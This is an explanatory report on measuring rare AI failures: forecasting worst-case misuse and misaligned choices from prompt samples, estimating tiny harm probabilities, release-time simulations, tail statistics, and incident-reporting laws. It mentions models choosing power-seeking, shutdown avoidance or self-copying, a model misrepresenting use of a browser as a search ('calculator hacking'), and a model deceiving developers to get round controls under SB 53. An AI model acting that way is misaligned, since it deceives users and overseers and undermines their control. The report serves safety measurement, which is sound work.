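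To study misuse, the researchers chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts for each question. The researchers tested two Claude models from 2024 and the base models they were developed from. For each prompt, they calculated the probability that the model would respond with a specific harmful sentence, which they could do without sampling repeatedly. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts.

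They compared the straight line with a bell curve fitted to the scores of all the test prompts, which assumes that −log p is lognormal. That curve depends mostly on ordinary prompts, while the line depends only on the ten riskiest. The table gives mean errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Line through top ten | Lognormal fit to all |
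|---|---|---|
| Misuse, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse, behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices, worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices, behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

A mean error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but 72% of forecasts of the worst misuse prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value. For the mean to be that high, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. A developer who sees one forecast can't easily tell which group it belongs to. The absolute errors were small, below 0.02 on average, because the probability of producing one exact sentence is usually tiny.

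The line's mean error fell from 2.0 with 100 test prompts to 1.3 with 1,000, while the lognormal fit barely improved. In a test of 100 prompts, the top ten are a tenth of the sample, and many of them aren't extreme.

The line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the lognormal fit. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is. But even a forecast that gave Q(n) exactly would be too low about 63% of the time, so 34% suggests that the line tends to overestimate. Jones and colleagues also noticed that the line's overestimates grew as they forecast further ahead.

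The probability of one exact sentence is a poor measure of misuse, because a model can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers therefore sampled 100 to 500 responses per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. When they forecast the worst of up to 10,000 prompts, the mean error was 0.17, a factor of 1.5. Assuming that the worst deployment prompt would be no worse than the worst test prompt gave an error of 0.47, a factor of 3. When no test prompt failed more than half the time but a deployment prompt did, the method predicted this in 75% of cases.

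The experiments on misaligned choices used ordinary instructions instead of attacks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 107 two-option questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown, or copying itself or important information elsewhere. The researchers wrote about 100,000 versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions that might make a model a legal or medical assistant. Forecasting matters most when no system prompt in the test makes the misaligned answer the more likely one. In those cases, the mean error was 0.19 for the line and 0.28 for the lognormal fit. When scores were averaged over ten questions, neither method was clearly better.

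The low errors for these choices don't mean that power-seeking is easier to forecast than misuse. A model probably picks a given answer from two options far more often than it writes an exact sentence, so there is less room for error measured in powers of ten. A model's choice on such a question may also differ from what it does as an agent.

### When the tail contains something new

The researchers could check their forecasts because all these deployments were small enough to test in full. Predicting the worst of a billion prompts from a test of 1,000 means extrapolating by a factor of a million, while the longest forecasts in the study extrapolated by a factor of 1,000. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones could have tails of a different shape.

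The researchers drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source. Real users may ask about things that were absent from the test, and attackers change their prompts after a refusal. Because these attackers are searching for rare failures, the number of prompts they send is a poor guide to how rare a failure they will find. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecasts during deployment, when the prompts come from actual users.

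A forecast can also fail even when the test and deployment prompts come from the same source. Suppose the model in the worked example also fails half the time on a kind of prompt that makes up 1 in 20,000 prompts. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 95% chance of containing none of these, so the forecast for 100,000 prompts would still be 0.13. The deployment would contain about five of them, so its worst-query risk would be at least 0.5.

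In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested forecasts on real prompts from WildChat conversations marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's response begins with an offensive word. Here too, the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they picked to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 deployment prompts. The forecast was about 60 times too low, although the deployment was only eight times the size of the test.

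Their analysis also helps explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts tended to be too high. The method treats the highest of 1,000 test scores as the level that about one prompt in 1,000 exceeds, but the share of prompts that exceed it, averaged on a logarithmic scale, is smaller. This makes the forecast too high for any model whose tail is a straight line. A curved tail can push the forecast either way, and a kind of prompt missing from the test pushes it down, so the bias that Jones and colleagues found is not a dependable safety margin.

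Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large simulated deployment, and train the model to reduce the forecast's error. The training can lower a prompt's risk but not raise it, which discourages the model from becoming predictable by failing more often. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared error by factors of 14 and about 60. On the toxic prompts, the typical improvement was about threefold. The training still needs a large and varied set of prompts, so dangers that nobody has thought to include remain a problem.

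### Measuring very small probabilities

The forecast also depends on accurate elicitation probabilities for the test prompts, and measuring them takes many responses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models. When each model gave its most likely response, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 responses per request, Llama responded harmfully at least once to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

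Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate rare failures from fewer responses. They alter the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, sample from that version, and correct for how much this changes each response's probability. Suppose a harmful response has a probability of 1 in a million in the original model and 1 in 100 in the unsafe one. Each time it appears, it counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. It should appear about ten times in 1,000 samples, which gives 10 × (1/10,000) ÷ 1,000, or 1 in a million, the probability in the original model. In their experiments, the method matched ordinary sampling with one-tenth to one-twentieth as many responses.

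They also found that a prompt's exact wording matters greatly. Another model rewrote each request in 25 ways, without trying to get around the safeguards. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful response from the model Phi-4 rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that a request is safe.

Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the rewritten requests to predict the worst-case risk among the other 70%, with good results. But they split the rewrites at random, so almost every request had versions in both groups. The result shows that the method can forecast the risk from new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than forecasting the risk from new requests.

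In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri also use a less safe version of a model, but they extrapolate from it. They blend it with the original model in different proportions, measure how often the blends comply with a harmful request, and extend the trend to the original. With Qwen 3 4B, their method needed up to 30 times fewer responses than ordinary sampling. That reduction applies to sorting requests into those that succeed at least once in 100,000 tries and those that never do, so it doesn't show that the estimated rates are equally accurate. Both methods also need access to the model's internals, which outside testers usually don't have for commercial models.

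Before this work, Wu and Hilton had studied a simpler problem, now known as low-probability estimation. The task is to estimate how often a small language model, given random inputs from a precisely defined source, will rank one particular token as the most likely next token. The model always picks its top token, so the randomness comes only from the inputs. Jones and colleagues study longer and more realistic responses, and their elicitation probabilities also reflect random variation in a model's responses to the same prompt.

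Researchers can check their methods on the simpler problem because its correct answers are known. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, an essay from the Alignment Research Center, explains the wider aim of developing methods that don't have to find an input on which a model behaves badly, since these could detect a broader range of catastrophic behaviour.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared methods for estimating probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Importance sampling often found no input that triggered the event, and so estimated zero. Another of Wu and Hilton's methods avoids zeros by recombining parts of the model's internal activations to create new examples, but it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates mattered about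 equally. When underestimates counted as much worse, the method that overestimates could do better, so a developer may reasonably prefer it for catastrophic failures.

Parulekar and Liu's method splits a rare event into a series of less rare steps. If each step keeps the most extreme tenth of the examples and generates new ones similar to them, three steps reach the most extreme 1 in 1,000. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* applies the same principle to commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without access to their internals. It estimated the probability of extremely long responses with as few as 200 evaluations. The prompts came from a mathematical procedure, so these probabilities are useful for comparing models but not for estimating how often users will see such long responses.

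### Forecasts around a model release

OpenAI has checked forecasts against what happened after it released a model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take recent ChatGPT conversations, have the new model write the next response, and count how often it misbehaves. They propose using these rates to inform release decisions and measuring them again after release. Unlike Jones and colleagues, they don't extrapolate to failures rarer than those in the sample.

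Researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 without looking at the actual rates, although the forecasts used a method that they changed after the release. When a behaviour's rate changed by at least half, the forecasts usually got the direction right. OpenAI also tests some types of prohibited content with deliberately difficult prompts. For those types, the forecasts were right in 12 of 13 cases, and the tests with difficult prompts were right in 7. Overall, though, the forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would match the previous model's.

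The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from differences between the simulation and the live service, not from changes in what users asked, so a larger sample of conversations would not have fixed it.

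Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. The chance of seeing it even once is about 10%. To estimate the rates of such failures, they suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for this afterwards, but that could still miss dangers that arise only when a new model can do things its predecessor couldn't.

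## Which statistics describe a tail, and how much data do they need?

Four statistics can describe the heaviest users and the longest agent runs already recorded in companies' logs: high percentiles, expected shortfall, top shares and counts above a fixed threshold. Forecasting methods, which are more complex, are for failures too rare to appear in a sample.

The examples in this section use the invented chatbot, with its 100,000 users and lognormal distribution (σ = 2), but measure use in units of 10 messages. The median is then 1 unit per user, and the mean is 7.4 units.

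### Percentiles and expected shortfall

A high percentile marks where a part of the tail begins. For a level q, such as 0.99, let z be the point on the standard bell curve with a fraction q below it. In a lognormal population, the percentile is

median × exp(σz).

At the 99th percentile z is 2.326, which gives exp(4.65), or about 105. One user in 100 uses more than that, but the percentile doesn't show how much more.

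Expected shortfall does, because it is the mean of the values beyond the percentile. With real data, an analyst adds up the use of the top 1% and divides by the number of people in it. For a lognormal population the formula is

mean × Φ(σ − z) / (1 − q),

which here is 7.39 × 0.372 / 0.01, or about 275. The average user in the top 1% therefore uses 2.6 times as much as the 99th percentile. On a standard bell curve the expected shortfall is only 15% above the percentile, so the percentile alone is a fair guide to the tail. In a Pareto distribution the ratio is α/(α − 1) at every level, which is 3 at α = 1.5 and more than 7 at α = 1.16.

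Expected shortfall can mislead because it is still a mean. The thousand heaviest users could average 275 units even if 999 of them used 110 each and the other, a runaway script, used about 165,000.

### Top shares and counts above a threshold

The top share follows from the expected shortfall. For the top fraction p of users, it is

p × expected shortfall / mean,

or 0.01 × 275 / 7.39, which gives the 37% from the first example. It measures inequality and not amounts, so it can fall just because ordinary users become more active.

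A count above a fixed threshold t is the number of users N multiplied by the fraction above t. In a lognormal population that is

N × (1 − Φ(ln(t / median) / σ)).

About 28 of the 100,000 users exceed a threshold of 1,000 units, and these 28 account for 7% of all use. A threshold is most useful when there is an outside reason for it, such as the number of hours an agent can safely run without supervision.

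The table shows how the measures respond to three different changes.

| Measure | At first | Everyone's use doubles | The number of users doubles | Only the 28 heaviest double their use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 99th percentile | 105 | 210 | 105 | 105 |
| Expected shortfall beyond it | 275 | 550 | 275 | 329 |
| Top 1% share | 37% | 37% | 37% | 41% |
| Users above 1,000 | 28 | 94 | 55 | 28 |

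No single measure responds to all three changes, but expected shortfall and the count together cover them. The count more than triples when everyone's use doubles, because many more users were just below the threshold than above it.

Counts can also rise because a company looks harder, as totals of banned accounts can. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) adds that a policy change can also raise counts, such as Twitter's published totals of removed posts.

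### Why computing services watch their slowest requests

Companies that run large websites faced a similar choice of statistics when setting targets for response times. *Amazon's Dynamo* (All Things Distributed, 2007), a paper by Amazon engineers, says the industry commonly used averages, medians and expected variance. Amazon found these inadequate for giving all customers a good experience "rather than just the majority". Customers with long purchase histories needed more processing, so some of the slowest responses went to the people who used the site most.

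Amazon therefore set its targets at the 99.9th percentile. For example, a service might have to answer 99.9% of requests within 300 milliseconds at a peak of 500 requests a second. At that peak, it can meet the target and still be late about once every two seconds. Amazon decided against a higher percentile because it found that the improvement would cost too much.

Amazon typically needed more than 150 services to build a single page. If each service is late once in 100 requests, independently of the others, 78% of pages wait for at least one late answer. If each is late once in 1,000, 14% of pages do.

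*The Tail at Scale* (2013), by Jeff Dean and Luiz André Barroso of Google, made this argument widely known. They imagine a server that typically responds in 10 milliseconds but takes a second or more for one request in 100. If a search needs answers from 100 such servers, 63% of searches take a second or more. The same calculation gives the chance of at least one failure in 100 tries with a model that fails 1% of the time. If a search needs answers from 2,000 servers that are each slow only once in 10,000 requests, almost one search in five is slow.

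Their measurements from a real Google service show the same effect. The 99th-percentile response time was 10 milliseconds for one randomly chosen server, 70 for the fastest 95% of servers to finish, and 140 for all of them to finish. Waiting for the slowest 5% therefore took up half of the total.

Measuring the tail also helped engineers shorten it. In one test, a program read 1,000 values from 100 servers. If a server hadn't answered within 10 milliseconds, the program sent the same request to another one. This reduced the 99.9th percentile of read time from 1,800 milliseconds to 74 and added only 2% more requests.

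Dean also worked with Elsworth and colleagues on Google's energy paper, which reports a median. The two papers are consistent because rare events have different effects in each case. A search has to wait for its slowest server, so rare delays affect many users. A rare, energy-intensive prompt adds to the total but doesn't increase the energy that other prompts use.

### Why bank regulators moved beyond a percentile

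Banks have to hold capital against possible trading losses, and regulators long based the amount on value at risk. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) defines this in its published rules as the worst expected loss over a set period at a chosen confidence level. At 99% confidence, it is the 99th percentile of losses.

The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012) proposed replacing value at risk with expected shortfall. The Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, was responding to the financial crisis, when banks had too little capital to absorb their losses. Its second consultation (2013) criticized value at risk for not capturing losses beyond the chosen percentile and said the old rules gave banks an incentive to take on tail risk.

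Suppose a contract earns a bank $1 million in 99.5% of periods and loses $1 billion in the other 0.5%. The 99% value at risk shows no loss. The 97.5% expected shortfall is about $199 million, because it averages the worst 2.5% of outcomes, and a fifth of those are the billion-dollar loss.

When the Committee replaced value at risk with expected shortfall, it lowered the confidence level from 99% to 97.5%, expecting to capture a "broadly similar" level of risk. On a standard bell curve the two measures are almost equal, at 2.33 and 2.34. In the lognormal example they are 105 and 152, so the change raises measured risk more when the tail is heavier.

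The Committee also expected generally more stable results, often with less sensitivity to extreme outliers. This is right for a bell curve, where the sampling error of the 97.5% expected shortfall is about 14% smaller than that of the 99th percentile. The advantage disappears in a very heavy tail. With 100,000 observations from the lognormal example, the typical error is about 4% for the expected shortfall and 2.4% for the percentile.

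Calm periods can also make a tail look too small. Under the 2013 proposal, banks would calculate expected shortfall for the most severe 12 months in a record going back at least to 2005. Many of the prices that affect a bank's portfolio don't have such long records, so the bank would use those that do and then scale up the result. If the expected shortfall from this smaller set is 80 for the worst year and 20 now, and the full set gives 30 now, the bank would use 80 × 30/20, or 120. The Basel Committee's *Minimum capital requirements for market risk*, the final standard, kept expected shortfall for banks that use their own models.

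### How few observations are in the tail

Only about one in 1,000 observations lies beyond the 99.9th percentile. A survey of 1,000 people therefore contains about one such person. A million agent turns contain about 1,000 such turns, which is enough to track that percentile, as Anthropic did for Claude Code. The table gives the typical sampling error for random samples from the lognormal example, calculated with standard large-sample formulas.

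| Measure | True value | Error with 1,000 users | Error with 100,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 | 8% | 0.8% |
| Mean | 7.4 | 23% | 2.3% |
| 99th percentile | 105 | 24% | 2.4% |
| 99.9th percentile | 483 | too few to estimate | 6% |
| Expected shortfall beyond the 99th | 275 | 56% | 5.6% |
| Share of users above 1,000 | 0.028% | too few to estimate | 19% |

The median's error is about a seventh of the expected shortfall's, which is a valid argument for using the median in small studies. The argument is much weaker for a company with complete logs, which can calculate each of these statistics exactly for its own users in a given month. The company still needs samples when people or expensive models have to read the conversations, and chance still affects comparisons between months.

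### Averages that barely settle

Ordinary error estimates can fail altogether for a Pareto distribution because they rely on the variance, the mean of the squared distances from the average. A Pareto mean is infinite when the tail index, α, is 1 or less. Squaring a Pareto value halves its tail index, so the variance is infinite when α is 2 or less. In that case, a spreadsheet will still calculate a finite variance from any sample, but the result tends to keep growing as more data arrive.

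When α is between 1 and 2, the mean exists, but the typical error of the average of n observations shrinks only in proportion to n^(1/α − 1). Halving the error takes four times as much data for a bell curve and eight times as much at α = 1.5. At α = 1.1, which is roughly the value that conversation lengths on Chai suggested, it takes about 2,000 times as much.

In *How Much Data Do You Need?*, Taleb (2018) estimates how many observations are needed for an average to be as stable as the average of 30 observations from a bell curve. His answer is 543 for a Pareto distribution with α = 3, and over a billion more for one close to the 80/20 rule. His shortcut formula seems to exaggerate both. At α = 3 the variance is finite, which guarantees that 114 observations are enough by the paper's own definition of stability. For the 80/20 case, the same definition gives about 1.6 million. That is still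 more than 50,000 times as many as for the bell curve, which supports his main point that heavy-tailed distributions can require far more data.

Taleb also found that a lognormal distribution behaves like a bell curve when σ is low and much like a power law when σ is high. An average can therefore settle slowly even when the variance is finite.

### Figures that rise with traffic

Top shares have a different problem, because small samples tend to understate them. Taleb and Douady (2014), in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, simulated samples from a Pareto distribution with α = 1.1, in which the top 1% hold 65.8% of the total:

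| Sample size | Average top 1% share in the sample |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40.5% |
| 100,000 | 53.9% |
| 100 million | 60.7% |

This happens partly because an enormous value adds to the total as well as to the top group's part of it. Suppose the top group has 40 of 100 units. Adding a user with 100 units raises the group's share to 70%, while adding one with 1,000 units instead raises it to 95%. The second user is ten times as heavy but moves the share less than twice as far, so the rare samples that include an extremely heavy user don't raise the average share enough to offset the many samples without one.

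Use of a service that grew from 1,000 users to 100,000 could therefore appear to become more unequal even if the underlying pattern stayed the same. Averaging the top shares of separate countries or products also understates the overall share. Taleb and Douady note that the bias affects lognormal distributions too, especially when the variance is high. The alternative is to estimate α first and calculate the share from it, but the result is sensitive to errors in α. An α of 1.5 gives a top 1% share of 22%, and an α of 1.2 gives 46%.

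Maximums depend even more directly on the amount of traffic. In the lognormal example, the heaviest of 1,000 users typically has about 600 units, and the heaviest of 100,000 has about 6,000. Doubling the number of users to 200,000 raises the typical maximum to about 8,000. A company's longest agent run could therefore be a third longer than last year's just because there were twice as many runs. Comparing equally large random samples from the two years would remove this effect.

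### Checking more of the risky cases

Random samples contain few rare harms, so reviewers can check more of the conversations that seem risky. This is stratified sampling, in which researchers divide the population into groups, sample each separately and weight the results by the groups' true sizes. Analysis Group's *YouTube’s VVR Methodology*, an assessment of how YouTube estimates views of rule-breaking videos, explains the idea with an opinion poll. If support is 5% among nine tenths of the population and 50% among the rest, overall support is 9.5%. A random sample of 200 people should include about 20 from the smaller group but could easily include 16 or 25. Stratified sampling removes that source of error by setting the number at 20.

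Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations and a classifier flags 10,000 of them as risky. Reviewers have time to read 2,000, so they pick 1,000 at random from the flagged conversations and 1,000 at random from the rest.

| Group | Conversations | Read | Harmful | Weight | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 10 | 3,000 |
| Not flagged | 990,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 990 | 990 |
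| Both | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 301 | | 3,990 |

Each sampled conversation's weight is the number of conversations it represents. Multiplying the number of harmful conversations in each group by the group's weight and adding the results gives 3,990 harmful conversations, a rate of 0.4%. Without the weights, the 301 harmful conversations in the sample of 2,000 would look like a rate of 15%.

*RealCompanion* (2026), a test of how well AI models use the history of long real-life conversations, avoids this mistake by keeping two groups of messages separate. One is a proportional sample, and the other contains messages that were more likely to require memory of earlier conversations. The researchers calculate rates for ordinary traffic only from the proportional sample, because a pooled rate would describe neither group.

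In the chatbot example, a simple random sample of 2,000 conversations would contain only about eight harmful ones. The stratified sample contains 301, which gives reviewers many more cases for judging severity. The estimated total improves less, with its typical error falling from about 1,400 conversations to about 1,000.

Most of the remaining error comes from the single harmful conversation that the classifier missed, which counts as 990 in the estimate. The estimate would have been 3,000 if reviewers had found no missed conversations, and 4,980 if they had found two. Reading 250 flagged and 1,750 unflagged conversations would give a better estimate of the rate, with a typical error of about 800, but would leave only about 77 harmful cases for studying the harms themselves.

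*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a finer version of this method every day to estimate the share of views that go to content that breaks a given rule. Items with more views or a higher risk score from another model are more likely to be sampled, and the calculation divides by each item's chance of selection to correct for this. For three kinds of violation, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violating items as sampling by views alone. A poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

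A language model labels the samples, and its mistakes can bias the result, as they can in estimates of distress. If its recall is r and its false-alarm rate is f, the correction is

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f).

If the measured rate is 0.5%, r is 90% and f is 0.1%, the true rate is about 0.44%. In regular use, Pinterest prefers to keep its main figure simple and monitor r and f separately.

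With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the kind of violation, Pinterest can typically detect a week-to-week change of 5% to 6.5% in the rate. More labels don't always help, because much of the daily variation comes from ambiguous cases and changes in what people post. Pinterest keeps the rates confidential.

A rate per view also doesn't show how many people saw the violating content. Dobi and colleagues suggest estimating this number by sampling users first and then some of each user's views, but they leave the details to future work.

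## What would a standard for reporting the tail require?

AI companies could calculate most of these statistics from logs they already have, but as of late 2026, the main laws and technical standards on AI reporting call for totals, averages and reports of individual incidents instead. Much of that information goes only to regulators.

### Energy under the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on AI. Its *Annex XI* (European Parliament and Council, 2024) requires developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and agents, to include the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model" in their technical documentation. If they don't know the consumption, they can base the figure on the computing resources they used.

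The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) provides a form for meeting this duty. The Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. On the form, developers report the total energy used for training in megawatt-hours. For use after release, they report only how much computation the model needs for a task they choose and describe, such as generating 100,000 tokens. The form's stated reason for this limit is that the energy needed to run a model depends on more than the model itself.

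The second number is useful for comparing models under fixed conditions, but it doesn't reflect actual use. It stays the same if the number of prompts doubles or if agents replace chats. It can also mislead about efficiency. If a new model needs half as much computation per token as the old one but writes four times as many tokens per job, it looks twice as efficient on the form even though each job takes twice as much computation.

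The public may never see either number. The European Commission's form marks both for regulators, who receive them only on request and must keep them confidential. The Code only encourages companies to consider publishing what they have documented. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later.

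### Serious incidents in Europe

The AI Act also deals with harm after a product's release. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the changes of July 2026, gives the current definition of a serious incident. It is a malfunction or other event that directly or indirectly leads to even a single death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

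Post-market monitoring means collecting and reviewing experience from a product's use to find out whether the product needs immediate correction. This definition doesn't specify which statistics a company should use, so it could monitor its average failure rate or its worst thousand conversations.

These duties don't yet apply to every system that the Act classifies as high-risk. The European Parliament gives the new dates for high-risk obligations as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. But a policy tracker's entry, Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems*, lists monitoring and incident reporting as in force since August 2, 2026 for some AI in regulated products. The delay seems to cover a different chapter of the Act.

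For the most powerful general-purpose models, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) commits companies to monitor their models after release and to use information about serious incidents when they reassess risks. But Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the Code doesn't settle the criteria for reporting serious incidents. Two companies could therefore report different numbers after identical events.

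### Fifty people or a billion dollars

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The definition covers four situations:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and this results in death or injury.
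- Developers lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm.

A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a crime or cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control.

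These thresholds catch the most severe incidents but miss damage that accumulates across smaller ones. Suppose a model attacks 30 hospitals in separate incidents and each attack causes $40 million in damage. The total is $1.2 billion, yet no single attack comes near the threshold. The Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in 2025 would probably not have qualified either, because it stole data from a few organizations.

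The final version of New York's RAISE Act, set out in the State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses almost the same definitions. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining, or having reason to believe, that it has occurred. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

California and New York exempt the incident reports from public records laws and will instead produce yearly summaries with "anonymized and aggregated information", starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Neither law specifies what the summaries should count, so a single total of incidents might be enough. Critical incidents should be so rare that many summaries could report none, and readers would learn little about smaller harms.

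Developers also have to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a model. Neither state specifies which statistics to report, so a company could report an average refusal rate without showing how the failures were distributed.

### A count that falls when the safeguard fails

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) comes closer to measuring ordinary users' distress. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines by their ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. From July 2027, their operators must report each year how many times they referred a user to a crisis service, and the state will post the data online.

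The count has no denominator, so an app with a million users and an app with 100 million could both report 10,000 referrals. It also doesn't show how many different people received the referrals. Operators can't add this context to the report, because the law limits it to "only" the listed items, but they could publish the context elsewhere.

More seriously, the count can look better when the chatbot performs worse. Suppose users express suicidal thoughts 1,000 times in a year, and the chatbot recognizes 900 of these cases and makes 900 referrals. If the next version recognizes only 600 of another 1,000, the published number drops by a third, and readers could conclude that fewer users were in danger.

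An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The first count would have had the same weakness as referral counts, but the second would have measured the product's own behaviour. The bill would also have required regular independent audits of the platforms. The final law includes none of these requirements.

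SB 243 contains one rule aimed at heavy use. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot has to suggest a break at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. But operators don't have to report how many minors talk for that long. OpenAI voluntarily published its own figure for such long use by teenagers.

### Carbon per unit of work

The Green Software Foundation, an industry group whose steering members include Google and Microsoft, has written a technical standard for the carbon emissions of AI systems. Green Software Foundation's *SCI for AI Specification Ratified* describes two scores, one for developing and deploying a model and one for running it. SCI stands for software carbon intensity. In Green Software Foundation's *Beyond Watts*, the group's executive director gives the formula as

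SCI = (O + M) per R.

O is the emissions from running the software, M is the emissions from making the hardware, and R is the functional unit, such as a token, a response or a completed task. The score is a mean per unit, so it doesn't show whether a few units caused most of the emissions.

The choice of R can reverse a comparison. Suppose one agent finishes a task with 10,000 tokens and 1 watt-hour, while another makes several mistakes and needs 100,000 tokens and 8 watt-hours. The second agent uses 20% less energy per token but eight times as much per task. The director therefore suggests measuring agents by completed tasks of an agreed quality. The director's notes aren't a formal position of the foundation, which is still developing similar standards for energy and water.

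| Rule | What the company has to report | Kind of figure | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, training | Energy used | Total | Regulators, on request |
| EU Code, use | Computation for one chosen task | Benchmark | Regulators, on request |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Individual reports | State, which writes a yearly summary |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | Individual reports | State, which writes a yearly summary |
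| California SB 243 | Crisis referrals | Yearly count | Public |
| SCI for AI | Emissions per functional unit | Mean | Depends on the company |

None of these figures is a distribution.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both let the state accept federal rules in place of its own, but only for incident reports and only if the federal rules are at least substantially equivalent. Developers would still have to send New York a copy of each report. A federal law would fill the gap in the table only if it also required developers to report how use and harm are spread among users.

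### A template for the whole distribution

The template below combines requests and practices from several fields, including Mytton's call for the 90th and 99th percentiles of energy per prompt, the severity categories that Anthropic's researchers used for banned accounts, and the Green Software Foundation director's view that a rate is incomplete without its unit. It is not an existing standard.

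All the numbers are invented. They describe one week at a chatbot company, during which 100 million users send 2.5 billion messages. The safety column counts responses that break the company's guidelines on self-harm.

| Field | Energy | Failed responses on self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Unit and denominator | One user message with every model call it triggers; 2.5 billion messages | One response; 2.5 billion responses to 100 million users |
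| Total | 3.75 gigawatt-hours | 60,000 failures, affecting 20,000 users |
| Median and mean | 0.2 and 1.5 Wh per message | 1 and 3 failures per affected user |
| High percentiles | 90th: 0.8 Wh; 99th: 20 Wh; 99.9th: 200 Wh | 99th: 35 failures per affected user |
| Share of the top 1% | 60% of the energy | 20% of the failures |
| Users affected, week and year | 0.5% and 2% sent a message that used over 100 Wh | 0.02% and 0.2% received a failed response |
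| Severity bands | 7.5 million messages over 100 Wh, of which 125,000 over 1,000 Wh | 54,000 slight, 5,900 serious, 100 grave |
| Error ranges | Total: ±2%; 99th percentile: ±30% | Total: 50,000 to 70,000; grave: 60 to 170 |
| Excluded or suppressed | Training, images, video and business customers | Business customers; descriptions of 40 grave cases, which remain in the counts |

In the energy column, a total estimated from the median alone would be 0.5 gigawatt-hours instead of 3.75. The top 1% of messages (25 million) average 90 watt-hours, so a company that wants to save electricity would start with those messages.

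The error ranges for the percentiles and the total differ because the company, like Google, can meter its machines but not individual messages. To calculate the percentiles, it would have to estimate how much of each machine's energy went to each message, perhaps from the number of tokens. It wouldn't need that estimate to calculate the total.

The median across all 100 million users would be zero, so the safety column gives the median and mean among affected users. At least half of them received only one failed response. But the top 1% of affected users, only 200 people, received 12,000 failures, an average of 60 each. Nobody could identify this group from the weekly share of 0.02%, though a small team could review all 200 accounts in a week.

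The yearly share assumes that 130 million people used the service during the year and that 260,000 of them received failed responses, each in four different weeks on average.

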